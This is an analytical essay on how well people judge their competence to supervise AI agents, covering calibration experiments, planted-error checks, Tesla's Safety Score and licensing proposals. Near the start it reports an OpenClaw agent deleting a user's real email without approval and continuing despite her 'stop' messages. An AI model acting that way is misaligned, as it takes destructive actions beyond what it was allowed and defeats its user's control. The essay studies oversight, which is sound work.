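Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director whose OpenClaw agent began deleting her email, attributed the incident partly to misplaced confidence. For weeks, the agent had waited for her approval when working on a small test inbox, but it did not on her real one.

In *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Landymore quotes her explanation on X: "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox". She added in another post that the agent had gained her trust by handling less important mail well. That evidence was real, but it came from an easier job, and the test inbox could not have shown her what the agent would do when a session grew too long for it.

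As a precaution, she had also deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She said she might have missed one and hadn't yet worked out whether that contributed to the incident. Preparing this carefully can make a person feel that they have dealt with the risk.

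Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that readers later told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only the word "stop". The messages in the screenshot that Willison described were longer, such as "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". If the readers were right, knowing this would have saved her the run to her computer. Responding to only one of these wordings would still be poor design, since few people in a hurry will remember which one works.

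The case shows that someone can work on AI safety professionally and still overestimate how well they have an agent under control. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, argued at a technology conference the following month that if a person in Yue's position has such problems, everyone should ask how to delegate to these systems safely. That is a fair question, but the case is weak evidence about other users. Alignment research takes different skills from supervising an agent in a mailbox, and people who work with AI may be more willing than others to try new tools on their own accounts.

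The incident also can't show how often such failures happen. Yue's post drew nearly 10 million views because of her job and because the agent failed dramatically. Users whose agents tidied their mail without trouble had nothing to post, and neither did users who still haven't noticed a missing message. The account is also Yue's own, and she explained her overconfidence only after she knew the outcome. If the agent had worked properly, she might have seen the same weeks of testing as sensible caution.

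Unlike the programmers who handed in defective code, she saw within minutes that something was wrong and tried to stop the agent. Her misjudgment came earlier, when she decided that the agent was ready for her real inbox and that she could control it there.

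## Can training or feedback improve self-judgment?

Training could teach someone who supervises an agent to catch more of its mistakes, or to know how many they are likely to miss. Suppose a user catches five errors out of ten but believes they catch nine. If a course raises the number they catch to seven and they still believe it is nine, they supervise better but have learned nothing about their own ability. A different course might leave them catching five but make them aware of it, so they can delegate less or ask a colleague to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught nearly twice as many silent defects after seeing their results, but their confidence hardly changed.

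The first course also narrows the gap between belief and performance from four errors to two. So when a study reports better calibration, its participants may have become more skilled without getting better at judging their own skill.

### A ten-minute lesson in logic

Kruger and Dunning tested whether teaching people a skill would also improve their judgment of their own ability. They gave 140 students ten puzzles. Each puzzle showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". The student had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. In this example the answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule.

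The bottom quarter, 37 students, got an average of 0.3 puzzles right but thought they had got 5.5. Half of all the students, chosen at random, then spent about ten minutes on a written lesson about such puzzles, while the others did something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and estimated their results again.

| Bottom quarter | Estimated score out of 10: before | Estimated score: after | Estimated percentile: before | Estimated percentile: after | Own answers marked accurately |
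|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesson (19 students) | 5.3 | 1.0 | 51 | 32 | 9.3 of 10 |
| Without the lesson (18 students) | 5.8 | 6.3 | 55 | 55 | 3.5 of 10 |

Top scorers who took the lesson raised their estimated percentile from 78 to 87, so it didn't simply make everyone more modest. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference between the two groups of low scorers either, because participants were randomly assigned to take the lesson.

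But the puzzles made it unusually easy for students to recognise their failure, because one rule of logic covers all ten and the low scorers had got almost all of them wrong. A low scorer who learned the rule and then marked all ten of their own answers as wrong would have been right about 9.7 of them, on average. Someone reviewing an agent's work has to find a few errors of different kinds among many sound steps, and the experiment doesn't show that a short lesson would help with that.

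Kruger and Dunning also note the paradox that they made people see their incompetence by making them competent. Many people use an agent because they lack a skill and don't want to spend months learning it. A short lesson is more promising if it teaches people to spot one kind of error, such as a program ignoring refunds.

### A tutorial for people who misjudge themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied how people who get advice from an AI assess themselves. Their 249 participants answered logic questions alone, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answers. The researchers set the AI to be right on four of every six questions. After six questions, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

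People who overrated themselves relied too little on the AI. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% among people who had estimated their score exactly. They also got fewer answers right, 45% compared with 61%. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers formed the groups. Rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, which makes the same estimate more likely to count as an overestimate.

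Half of the participants then took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers, explained their mistakes, and included two questions the AI got wrong. Among those who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. When people who had overrated themselves disagreed with the AI, the share of answers they got right rose from 27% to 41%, although this narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. But among people who had underrated themselves, overall accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. Highlighting the parts of the text behind the AI's suggestions improved neither people's self-assessment nor their reliance on the AI.

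He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial gave people who had underrated themselves an exaggerated sense of being better than the AI. Regression to the mean is at least as plausible, since people who do unusually well on six questions are likely to have underestimated their score. Both groups did move towards the overall average of 57%. Across all participants, He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance between those who had taken the tutorial and those who hadn't.

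*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) later reanalyzed the same data, looking only at questions on which the AI gave misleading advice, the closest to what a supervisor faces. It estimates that the tutorial lowered accuracy on these questions by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher. So even if the tutorial helped people judge their own performance, the reanalysis found no sign that it helped them resist the AI's mistakes.

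### Practice at being the right amount sure

He and colleagues asked people to estimate a total score, but a supervisor also has to judge single cases. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared three ways of making people's confidence in single judgments more accurate. They asked 241 people to predict strangers' incomes from short profiles and say how sure they were. One group first had to explain why their prediction might be wrong, a second could bet on it, and a third practised on 20 profiles. After each practice profile, the third group learned whether they had been right and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. They then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. A control group had no help.

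Arguing against oneself and practising with feedback both improved accuracy and calibration. Betting improved accuracy but did not reliably improve calibration, so more accurate answers probably don't fully explain the other two groups' better calibration. People found arguing against themselves tiring. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members thought their confidence was more appropriate than the argument and feedback groups thought theirs was.

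Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback exercise on 117 people who also received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Those who had practised rejected fewer of its correct suggestions, but they did not accept significantly fewer of its wrong ones. They tended to choose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's, so they made more errors when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. For someone supervising an agent, accepting wrong work is usually a greater danger than rejecting correct work, and the exercise didn't clearly reduce it.

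Seeing an AI express doubt can also teach people to be less sure. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 beginners judged how likely it was that white blood cells in pictures were of a type that can indicate cancer. They made 100 judgments with the right answer shown after each, and another 100 with the assessment of an AI that was about 94% accurate shown after each. One group saw cautious probabilities from the AI, another saw probabilities that matched its high accuracy and were therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only its verdicts. All three groups then worked alone.

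Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. That group's average error fell from .063 to .041 (0 is perfect), while the other groups barely changed. They became less certain in general but did not learn which cells deserved more doubt. That would be of little use to Ruth, the imagined reviewer who was equally sure of every verdict.

People's confidence tends to follow the AI's, so whether working with an AI improves their self-judgment depends on how confident the AI is. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), overconfident people judge themselves more accurately if the AI expresses less confidence than they have, and less accurately if it expresses more. Working with an agent that reports every job as complete would therefore be a poor way to learn self-judgment.

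People more readily learn how far to trust a particular AI. Over 50 trials in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's displayed confidence to judge whether it was right. When the AI was overconfident, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. Even when its confidence signals were reversed, their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%. Such practice could make someone better at supervising an agent without teaching them much about their own limits.

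It isn't clear how long these improvements last. Kruger and Dunning, He and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and the researchers who ran the blood-cell experiment all trained and tested people within a single session.

### Prompts and pauses

Other researchers have tried to make people think harder at the moment of decision. Mitchell and colleagues call such measures "strategic friction". A product might ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's, let them decide when to see its output, or require explicit verification before a consequential step. In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, people relied less on wrong advice if they had to wait for it, ask for it or answer first. These measures reduced this reliance more than simple explanations did. However, this is evidence about what advice people accept, and they may become more careful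 without learning how competent they are.

Later results with reflection prompts are less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving their final assessment, some had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step failed, some did both, and the rest only clicked "Proceed". The people asked to identify an assumption judged the work most accurately, but they were not significantly more accurate than those who only clicked.

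After statistical adjustment, the result reversed, and looking for assumptions seemed to make people less accurate than clicking "Proceed". In the adjusted analysis, people also did better on tasks with planted errors, but the raw figures show that they did worse, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong judgments. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment is poor evidence for or against the prompts.

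Warnings can make people trust an AI less without helping them tell good advice from bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) studied how 400 people responded to three changes to a chatbot's advice, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. The changes reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't improve people's ability to tell when to rely on the chatbot. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised average confidence only slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81, and didn't improve accuracy.

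Feedback about people's own habits has had a clearer effect. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had people practise fractions with a chatbot that gave full solutions only on request. In a randomised experiment with 704 participants, some saw messages between exercises about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer. They also raised the odds of a correct answer on a later test without AI by about 50%, which would take someone from a 50% chance of getting a question right to about 60%. Offering points for using less help had no detectable effect on either outcome. The study mainly measured behaviour and skill, so it doesn't establish that the messages made people better judges of their ability.

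### An exercise for an agent's user

A useful exercise would measure skill and self-knowledge separately. Suppose a bookkeeper uses an agent to match payments to invoices. A colleague takes 40 matches known to be right and puts errors in ten, choosing ones the agent could plausibly make, including some the usual automatic check would miss. The bookkeeper knows there may be errors, but not how many.

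1. Before starting, the bookkeeper predicts what percentage of the errors they will catch and what percentage of the correct matches they will wrongly reject.
2. They review the matches on their usual screen and in the time they would normally have. For each one, they give a verdict and say how sure they are before asking the agent for an explanation. If they reject a match, they also correct it.
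3. They see their results beside their predictions, along with their average confidence when they were right and when they were wrong. For every error they missed, they see a check that would have exposed it.
4. They repeat the exercise with new matches and a different number of errors, sometimes none.
5. They try again some weeks later, and after any major update to the agent.

The exercise has to count false alarms as well as caught errors, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. *EduPanel* (2026) counted both when experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so an exercise made up mostly of large errors would overstate people's ability. The experts also rarely revised their own ratings, even when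 they had recognised a problem in the AI's, which is a reason to have the bookkeeper correct errors as well as spot them.

The chart of confidence matters because showing people the right answers may not be enough. In the blood-cell experiment, people were still far too certain after 100 judgments, even though they saw the right answer immediately after each one. In Ma and colleagues' exercise, which did work, people also saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy.

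Suppose the bookkeeper predicts they will catch 80% of the errors but catches only four out of ten. In the next round, they predict 50% and catch six out of ten. Their catch rate has risen by 20 points, and the gap between prediction and result has shrunk from 40 points to 10. If they had predicted 80% again, the gap would still have shrunk to 20 points, but only because they had got better at catching errors.

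One round gives only a rough measure. A person who catches half of such errors in the long run will catch three to seven out of ten in about 90% of rounds. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, trainers often need 100 or more judgments to estimate how badly calibrated someone is. Collecting that many here would take at least three rounds.

None of these experiments tested the whole sequence. People also look harder for errors when they know someone may have planted them, so the bookkeeper should expect to catch fewer on an ordinary day.

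## Can the software measure whether a user is competent to supervise?

The bookkeeper's exercise needs a colleague and 40 prepared matches, and few people who use an agent at home or in a small firm will arrange that. The agent's own software could collect some of the same evidence, since it already shows the user what the agent proposes and records the user's answer. A tool-side check is a measurement of the user's competence by the software. The maker could show the user the result as feedback, or use it in a competence gate, a rule that lets a person use a function only after showing some skill. The software could quiz the user before the first job, plant errors among the agent's real proposals, track the user's behavior, or record which of the user's corrections proved right.

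### A quiz before the first job

An entry quiz might ask the user which of five commands would delete files, or ask them to find the wrong total in a small spreadsheet. It measures skill in the task and perhaps some knowledge of how agents fail. It needs only a set of questions with known answers, with no data from the user's real work.

The figures for the 20-question grammar test suggest that even a short quiz should measure competence better than a self-rating. Entry tests have also had some success at airports. After at least a year in the job, baggage screeners chosen partly by an X-ray recognition test were better at detecting threats than screeners hired without it.

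A quiz is an imperfect test of supervision because people taking it know there is something to find and are making an effort. Someone who can explain exactly what a dangerous command does may still approve it when busy. Users can also paste the questions into a chatbot. A pass becomes less informative as the agent changes and the user gives it new kinds of work.

### Planted errors

The software can test a user during ordinary work by planting a proposal already known to be wrong. The proposal takes the same form as a real one, and the software blocks it whatever the user answers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this as a way to find out whether human approval works as a safeguard. If reviewers approve as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy allows. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for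 Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, also recommend adding known-bad outputs to those awaiting approval. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) describes a similar method for quality control of exam questions written by AI. Human reviewers periodically receive a question whose correct assessment the organisers already know.

Of the four checks, this one comes closest to oversight competence, because the user needs both skill and attention to pass. The difficulty is collecting enough items. For a user who really catches a share p of such errors, the 95% margin of error after n items is about

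1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table assumes a true catch rate of 50% and one planted item in every 50 prompts.

| Planted items | Margin of error | Prompts the user has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 500 |
| 50 | ±14 points | 2,500 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 5,000 |
| 200 | ±7 points | 10,000 |

Suppose a product lets the agent work more freely once the user has caught at least 70% of the planted errors. With ten planted errors, a user whose true catch rate is 50% would pass about 17% of the time, and a user whose true catch rate is 80% would fail about 12% of the time. With 50, those figures fall to about 0.3% and 3%. But a user who gets 40 prompts a working day would need about three months to see 50 planted errors, and by then the maker may have replaced the agent's model.

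Those 50 items also cover only one kind of job. A user who reliably refuses dangerous commands may still miss a wrong total, and scoring five kinds of work separately would take 12,500 prompts. A single combined score would be quicker to get, but it would let skill at the common jobs hide weakness at a rare one.

The experts in *EduPanel* caught the largest planted errors nearly twice as often as the smallest, so the same person could pass or fail depending on how difficult the planted errors are to catch.

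A few planted items per user can still reveal a problem. A user who catches half of all errors would miss ten in a row only about one time in 1,000, so ten straight misses are a strong sign that something is wrong. The product could then suggest a break or show fewer prompts at a time, which would do little harm if the user was just unlucky. Planted items can also measure a group's catch rate, to within about 3 percentage points if 1,000 users each see one item. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used this design, which can show whether a kind of prompt works but can't assess an individual tester.

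Some errors are harder to plant safely than others. The software can block a fake command, but it has to remove a false figure from someone's accounts after the test. If the removal fails, the test has caused the damage it was meant to prevent.

### Planted threats at the airport

Airports have planted test items for more than 20 years. In "threat image projection", the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was a planted one. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without the added image.

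Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1,199,838 planted threat images. About one bag in 34 carried an image. On average, a screener was shown 345 images in half a year, spread across roughly 12,000 bags.

The researchers wanted to know how many images it takes to measure a screener reliably. Reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than from chance. On average, it took 125 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but want at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a low score has consequences for the person. It often does, because European Union rules require extra training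 for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores.

These numbers are high partly because trained and certified screeners differ so little. Users of an agent probably differ more. If their true catch rates averaged 50%, 50 items would give a reliability of about 0.9 with a standard deviation of 20 points, but only about 0.3 with a standard deviation of 5 points. A maker would have to collect data to find out which case applies.

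The scores were related to real performance. The airport regularly sent people through security with hidden prohibited items, and Buser and colleagues compared nearly 1,200 of these covert tests with the same screeners' scores on planted images. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% detection rate to about 85%. The scores included planted images from the six months after each covert test as well as the six months before, so the result doesn't quite show that scores predict later performance. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of .31 between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

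Screeners did better on planted images than on covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would find 90% of real threats. One reason may be that some images look fake. Screeners at another airport thought that about a third of them looked fake. As the average score rose over the four years, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.9 also rose, from 357 in the first half-year to 728 in the last, which was more than any screener saw. Scores hardly separate people when nearly everyone is close to the maximum. The records can't show whether the screeners became more skilled or learned to recognise the pictures.

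An agent's users would have the same opportunity. They will notice if every test is a crude command to erase the disk, and they can post screenshots of tests online. A maker would need a large, regularly renewed stock of realistic errors fitted to the user's own work. Even good tests can lead to a bad habit. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe as soon as the machine reports that nothing was planted. Similarly, a user who has refused ten bad commands and learned each time that it was a test could reasonably start to assume that bad commands are tests.

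Planting has a benefit beyond measurement, though. People overlook things they rarely see, and planted images make threats less rare and give immediate feedback. A user who sees one obvious planted error a week may read the agent's other prompts more carefully.

The airport's system also had no usable data on false alarms, which an agent's software would have to count, as the bookkeeper's exercise does.

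### Speed, edits and approvals

Software can record behaviour without the user noticing, whereas planted items interrupt people. It could log how long a prompt stays open, how often the user edits or refuses a proposal, and whether they open the details. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists several such measures as evidence about human approval. Every prompt adds data, so the records grow quickly, but it is often unclear what they mean.

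Time is the clearest example. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code waited longer in a queue. Software that treated slower reviews as more careful would have rated these reviewers higher over time. But their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of their reviews.

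A product can measure how long a prompt is on the screen, but a person who has left the desk produces the same log entry as one who is reading closely. The approval rate is also ambiguous. Yu and colleagues think reviewers approved more of the agents' code over time because habit made them less careful. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, which supports this explanation. But the study had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, some of the extra approvals were right.

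The words that users type contain more information than their clicks. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) uses a language model to read a developer's side of a session with a coding agent and describe how the developer works, such as how they correct the agent, how much freedom they give it and whether they ask for tests. This method could identify habits that matter for supervision, but it could also give credit for the wrong ones, such as asking an agent to check its own code, which was among the weak checks in *Looks Fine to Me*.

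### A record of which corrections proved right

Users' behaviour would be easier to interpret if the software also had a record of whether they were right. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, had such data from an accounting product made by their employer, Docyt. A model assigns each transaction to a category, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects the category. The study covers 541,621 reviews by 483 bookkeepers over six months. They confirmed the model's choice 71% of the time.

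Sinha and Pandey first built a profile of expertise from behaviour alone. Review time made up 40% of the profile, how rarely bookkeepers reversed their own decisions made up 30%, and how consistent they were made up the other 30%. Sinha and Pandey then compared the profile with whether corrections "survived", meaning that no other reviewer later overturned them. They scored each bookkeeper separately for each client, since someone may know one business better than another. The table shows the bookkeeper-client pairs in which the bookkeeper rarely reversed a decision.

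| Group | Pairs | Behaviour profile, out of 100 | Corrections that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Experts" | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| "Overconfident" reviewers | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

The profile therefore ranked the wrong group highest. Sinha and Pandey conclude that quick, decisive behaviour indicates expertise only in people whose decisions turn out to be right, and that nobody should judge an individual on behaviour alone.

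The contrast between 99.2% and 5.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used survival to sort the pairs. They called those at 85% or above "experts" and everyone else "overconfident", so the two groups had to differ on survival. Nobody asked the bookkeepers how confident they were, so "overconfident" here means only that they rarely changed their minds and their corrections didn't last.

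Those people also seem to have made very few corrections. Across the whole product, between 98.5% and 99.4% of corrections survived, however long the bookkeeper had worked for the client. If that total includes a group with 5.2% survival, the group made at most about 2% of all corrections, or only four or five per pair in six months. A survival rate calculated from four corrections is mostly noise. It is also unclear from the published definition how pairs with no corrections were counted. If they counted as 0%, many of the "overconfident" reviewers simply never overruled the model.

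That would also help to explain their high profile scores. The consistency part measures how many times in a row a person does the same thing and gives full marks for an average run of five or more, so someone who confirms almost everything gets full marks. Someone who corrects 29% of entries (the average for the product) in no particular order has an average run of about 2.4 and loses 15 of the profile's 100 points. The gap to be explained is only 6 points. A profile without this flaw might not have ranked the groups the wrong way round, although the study's general warning would still apply.

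Survival is also a weak measure of whether a correction was right. A correction survives if a second person checks it and agrees, but also if nobody looks at it again. A bookkeeper at Docyt usually looks after the same clients for months, so second checks may be rare. Survival measures only corrections, so it misses errors that the bookkeeper confirmed, which are the failures that matter most in supervision.

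The finding about experience has the same problem. Survival was 98.6% in a bookkeeper's first week with a client and hardly changed after that. Sinha and Pandey take this as a sign that good judgment is a stable trait rather than something people learn on the job. But a measure that starts at 98.6% has almost no room to rise, and a bookkeeper with ten years' experience counts as a beginner with each new client. The result is still a reason for a product not to treat months of use as proof of competence, and *Looks Fine to Me* gives a different one.

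Sinha and Pandey were employees of the vendor, so they had an interest in presenting their product's data as a good guide to who is competent. They deserve credit for reporting that their own profile failed. Their data can't show whether a record of outcomes would do better, because they used that record as the standard and had nothing independent to test it against.

To work for agents, such a record would need second opinions on a random sample of approvals as well as refusals. An accounting firm or a software team could arrange these reviews, and a software team also learns which approved changes it later had to undo. A mailbox owner has no second reviewer and may be the only person who knows whether the insurer's letter mattered.

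### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla's Safety Score is the closest precedent for using software to assess users' competence before giving them access. In 2021, Tesla began using the score to decide which owners could try the beta version of Full Self-Driving, which drives while a person watches and stays ready to take over. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Safety Score will eventually predict crash probability, CEO Elon Musk says* reports that the beta's first expansion, that October, was to include about 1,000 drivers, all with a perfect score of 100.

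The car calculated the score from its own sensors. In an early version described in Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, the formula for predicted collisions per million miles was

0.683 × 1.0145^W × 1.127^B × 1.020^T × 1.0014^F × 1.318^D

W is the number of collision warnings per 1,000 miles. B is the percentage of braking that was hard, T is the percentage of turning that was sharp, and F is the percentage of time behind another car that the driver spent too close to it. D is 1 if the car shut off its automatic steering because the driver had ignored three warnings to pay attention, and 0 otherwise. The day's score was 115.4 minus 22.5 times the formula's result, so a driver with none of these events got 100.

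Only D related to supervising. The formula ignored everything else that happened while automatic steering was on. Being locked out for inattention would lower a driver's score from 100 to 95, while the maximum amount of hard braking the formula counted would lower it to 78. Tesla was therefore selecting people to supervise its driving software mainly by how smoothly they drove without it.

Even as a measure of driving, the score had gaps. In a test drive reported by InsideEVs, the driver could speed, run red lights and leave his indicators off without losing points. The reward also changed how people drove, sometimes for the worse. Vice quoted one driver who was raising his score by not braking for a cyclist who crossed against a red light, and by driving round the block a few times before going home. People will game any check that unlocks something they want. If an agent's software rewarded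 long review times, users would learn to leave the review window open without reading it.

Tesla derived the formula from six billion miles of driving, so it probably had some connection with collisions, but the company's description doesn't say how accurately it predicted them. In October 2021, Tesla said that customers using the score were 30% less likely to be in a collision (Mihalascu, 2021, *Tesla Says Safety Score Users Are 30% Less Likely To Crash*). But this compares people who used the score with people who didn't. The drivers of about 150,000 cars were using it to qualify for the beta, which gave them a strong reason to be careful for a while. To show that screening drivers by score worked, Tesla would have had to compare high scorers with low scorers while both were supervising the software, which it could hardly do while it kept low scorers out.

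By September 2022, Tesla had lowered the score required to join the beta from 100 to 80, according to MobileSyrup. Two months later it dropped the requirement and opened the beta to every owner in North America who had paid for the option, then priced at $15,000, according to *Tesla's Full Self Driving Software Now Open to All* (Hope, 2022). A company has a reason to relax any test that keeps customers from using a function they have paid for.

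Tesla still collects the driving data and calculates the score, which it uses to set premiums for customers who buy its insurance. Tesla's *Safety Score* describes the current version, which automatically gives every mile under supervised self-driving a 100. An owner who scores 70 when driving by hand but leaves 80% of the miles to the car gets a combined score of 94. The combined score therefore doesn't measure how well people supervise, because it counts their supervision as perfect on every self-driven mile.

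### What the software has to know about the user

Privacy matters even when a check begins with a narrow purpose, as the move from beta access to insurance shows. Makers of agents could use competence data in similar ways, and an employer might want to see which of its staff click without reading. The checks differ greatly in how much data they collect. Whether it is fair to monitor users for their own protection is a separate question.

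Reading the user's prompts is the most intrusive method, because people tell an agent about their health, money and colleagues. A quiz produces a single score. Planted items need a list of hits and misses, though making them realistic may require reading the user's files. Timing data build up a record of when and how steadily a person works. Tracking outcomes requires keeping data for months and showing one person's work to another.

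The software could do much of this on the user's own device, choosing the planted errors and keeping the count there, and telling only the user that they had missed eight of the last ten. That works for feedback, where nobody gains by cheating. But a gate needs a result that the maker or employer can trust, and a score kept on the user's device is easier to falsify. Even a score that hasn't been falsified might describe the wrong person. Tesla's score belongs to the car, so a couple who share a car also share a score, and colleagues who share an agent's account would too.

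## Could a licence or certificate show that someone can supervise an agent?

A score calculated by an agent's maker is of limited use to anyone else. An employer, insurer or court would want a result that is tied to a named person and comes from someone with no product to sell. Drivers and pilots get such results from official tests, and some people want to test users of AI agents the same way.

Registration, certification and licensing have different requirements. Registration puts a name on a list so that the authorities know whom to contact, but it doesn't test anyone. Certification is voluntary. Anyone may do the work, but certificate holders can show that they met a standard. Licensing makes it illegal to do the activity without a permit. Official names don't always match these meanings. The EU's "certificate of competency" for drone pilots is a licence, because flying most drones without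 one is illegal.

US Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on AI agents in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), the bill would require agents that act for people on large online platforms, and the companies that offer them, to register with the Federal Trade Commission. The agents' users would not have to register or prove anything.

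### Two proposals for licensing users

One proposal for an "AI driver's licence" dates from when GPT-4o was among the most capable models. It would require a licence for everyone who uses an "advanced" AI system, meaning one in the EU's high-risk category. Applicants would complete an online course in ethics and safety and an exam, spending perhaps five to twelve hours in total. An international standards body such as the ISO would set the requirements. Independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit those organisations. Companies that offer advanced systems would have to check their customers' licences or face penalties. A single licence would cover every system and might never expire.

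The proposal's main aim is to reduce misuse. Its supporters accept that a licence can't guarantee that an AI system behaves safely when its user means well, which is the situation a supervisor has to deal with. They also expect the cheapest and most convenient licences to sell best, and welcome this because it would speed up adoption. But unless the audits were strict, this competition would also reward whichever organisation set the easiest exam.

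RealistSec's *The Autonomous License Compact*, published on the code-sharing site GitHub, proposes a licence for people who use AI agents. Users who passed a test and proved their identity would get agents with more freedom and fewer refusals. AI providers that checked their users' licences would no longer be liable for what those users' agents did. Companies would be able to insure their agents. RealistSec believes no insurer will cover agents today because nobody can show that the operators are competent.

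Most employees wouldn't need a licence. Junior developers could build agents and test them in an isolated environment, but only a licensed "Principal Operator" could release one for real use, much as a qualified engineer signs off a junior's drawings. A company whose agents dealt with customers would need an operating permit, a minimum number of licensed staff and insurance. If its agents handled money or critical infrastructure, it would also need audit trails and a named operator for each system.

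The test would cover what autonomous operation means, what harm agents can do, how one agent can start others, how to set up limits and stop functions, what the operator is liable for, and how much care they must take. Someone who knew all this would be better prepared than most users. But nothing on the list requires applicants to find an error in an agent's work, so a person could pass and still hand in a program that ignores refunds, like the one in *Looks Fine to Me*.

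The providers would enforce the system. RealistSec estimates that well over 90% of agents rely on models that run on the servers of a few large companies. Those companies would require a valid licence key from any autonomous agent, then give it a 15-minute pass. If an agent misbehaved, a regulator or the provider could revoke the licence, and the model would stop responding. RealistSec calls this instant, but an agent that had just renewed its pass could continue for 15 minutes. By comparison, Summer Yue was shouting at her mail agent after three minutes. RealistSec acknowledges that scripts the agent had already started might keep running, and that the check would not cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

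The bargain also creates bad incentives. Providers would run the test, although RealistSec wants outside experts to design it. Each time someone passed, the provider would gain a customer for its most capable product and protection from that customer's lawsuits. Tesla had less to gain, yet it soon relaxed its Safety Score requirement and then dropped it. Legal protection would also give providers less reason to build agents that people can supervise. A licensed operator could be held liable for a failure that nothing on the screen revealed, and the law would then create the "moral crumple zone" that Passi and Singh warn about.

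AI companies that run access programmes for their most powerful models generally ask applicants who they are and what they want the model for, to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. A security researcher with a verified identity and a legitimate project may pass these checks and still be a poor supervisor.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer than either proposal to a working rule on competent supervision. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. It doesn't prescribe a test, a pass mark or a certificate.

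It also covers only some agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act regulates AI systems largely according to their use and has no legal category for agents. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. An agent that processes invoices is high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, and a customer service agent is high-risk if it feeds into decisions on credit or insurance. Their survey of uses doesn't list ordinary coding agents as high-risk. A bookkeeper who uses an agent to match payments to invoices would therefore usually fall outside the rule, even if the payments were large.

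In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment kept the sentence about competent oversight unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows, but postponed the date it takes effect. That date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

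According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams that need to document competent oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for supervising the system, but not whether they can do it.

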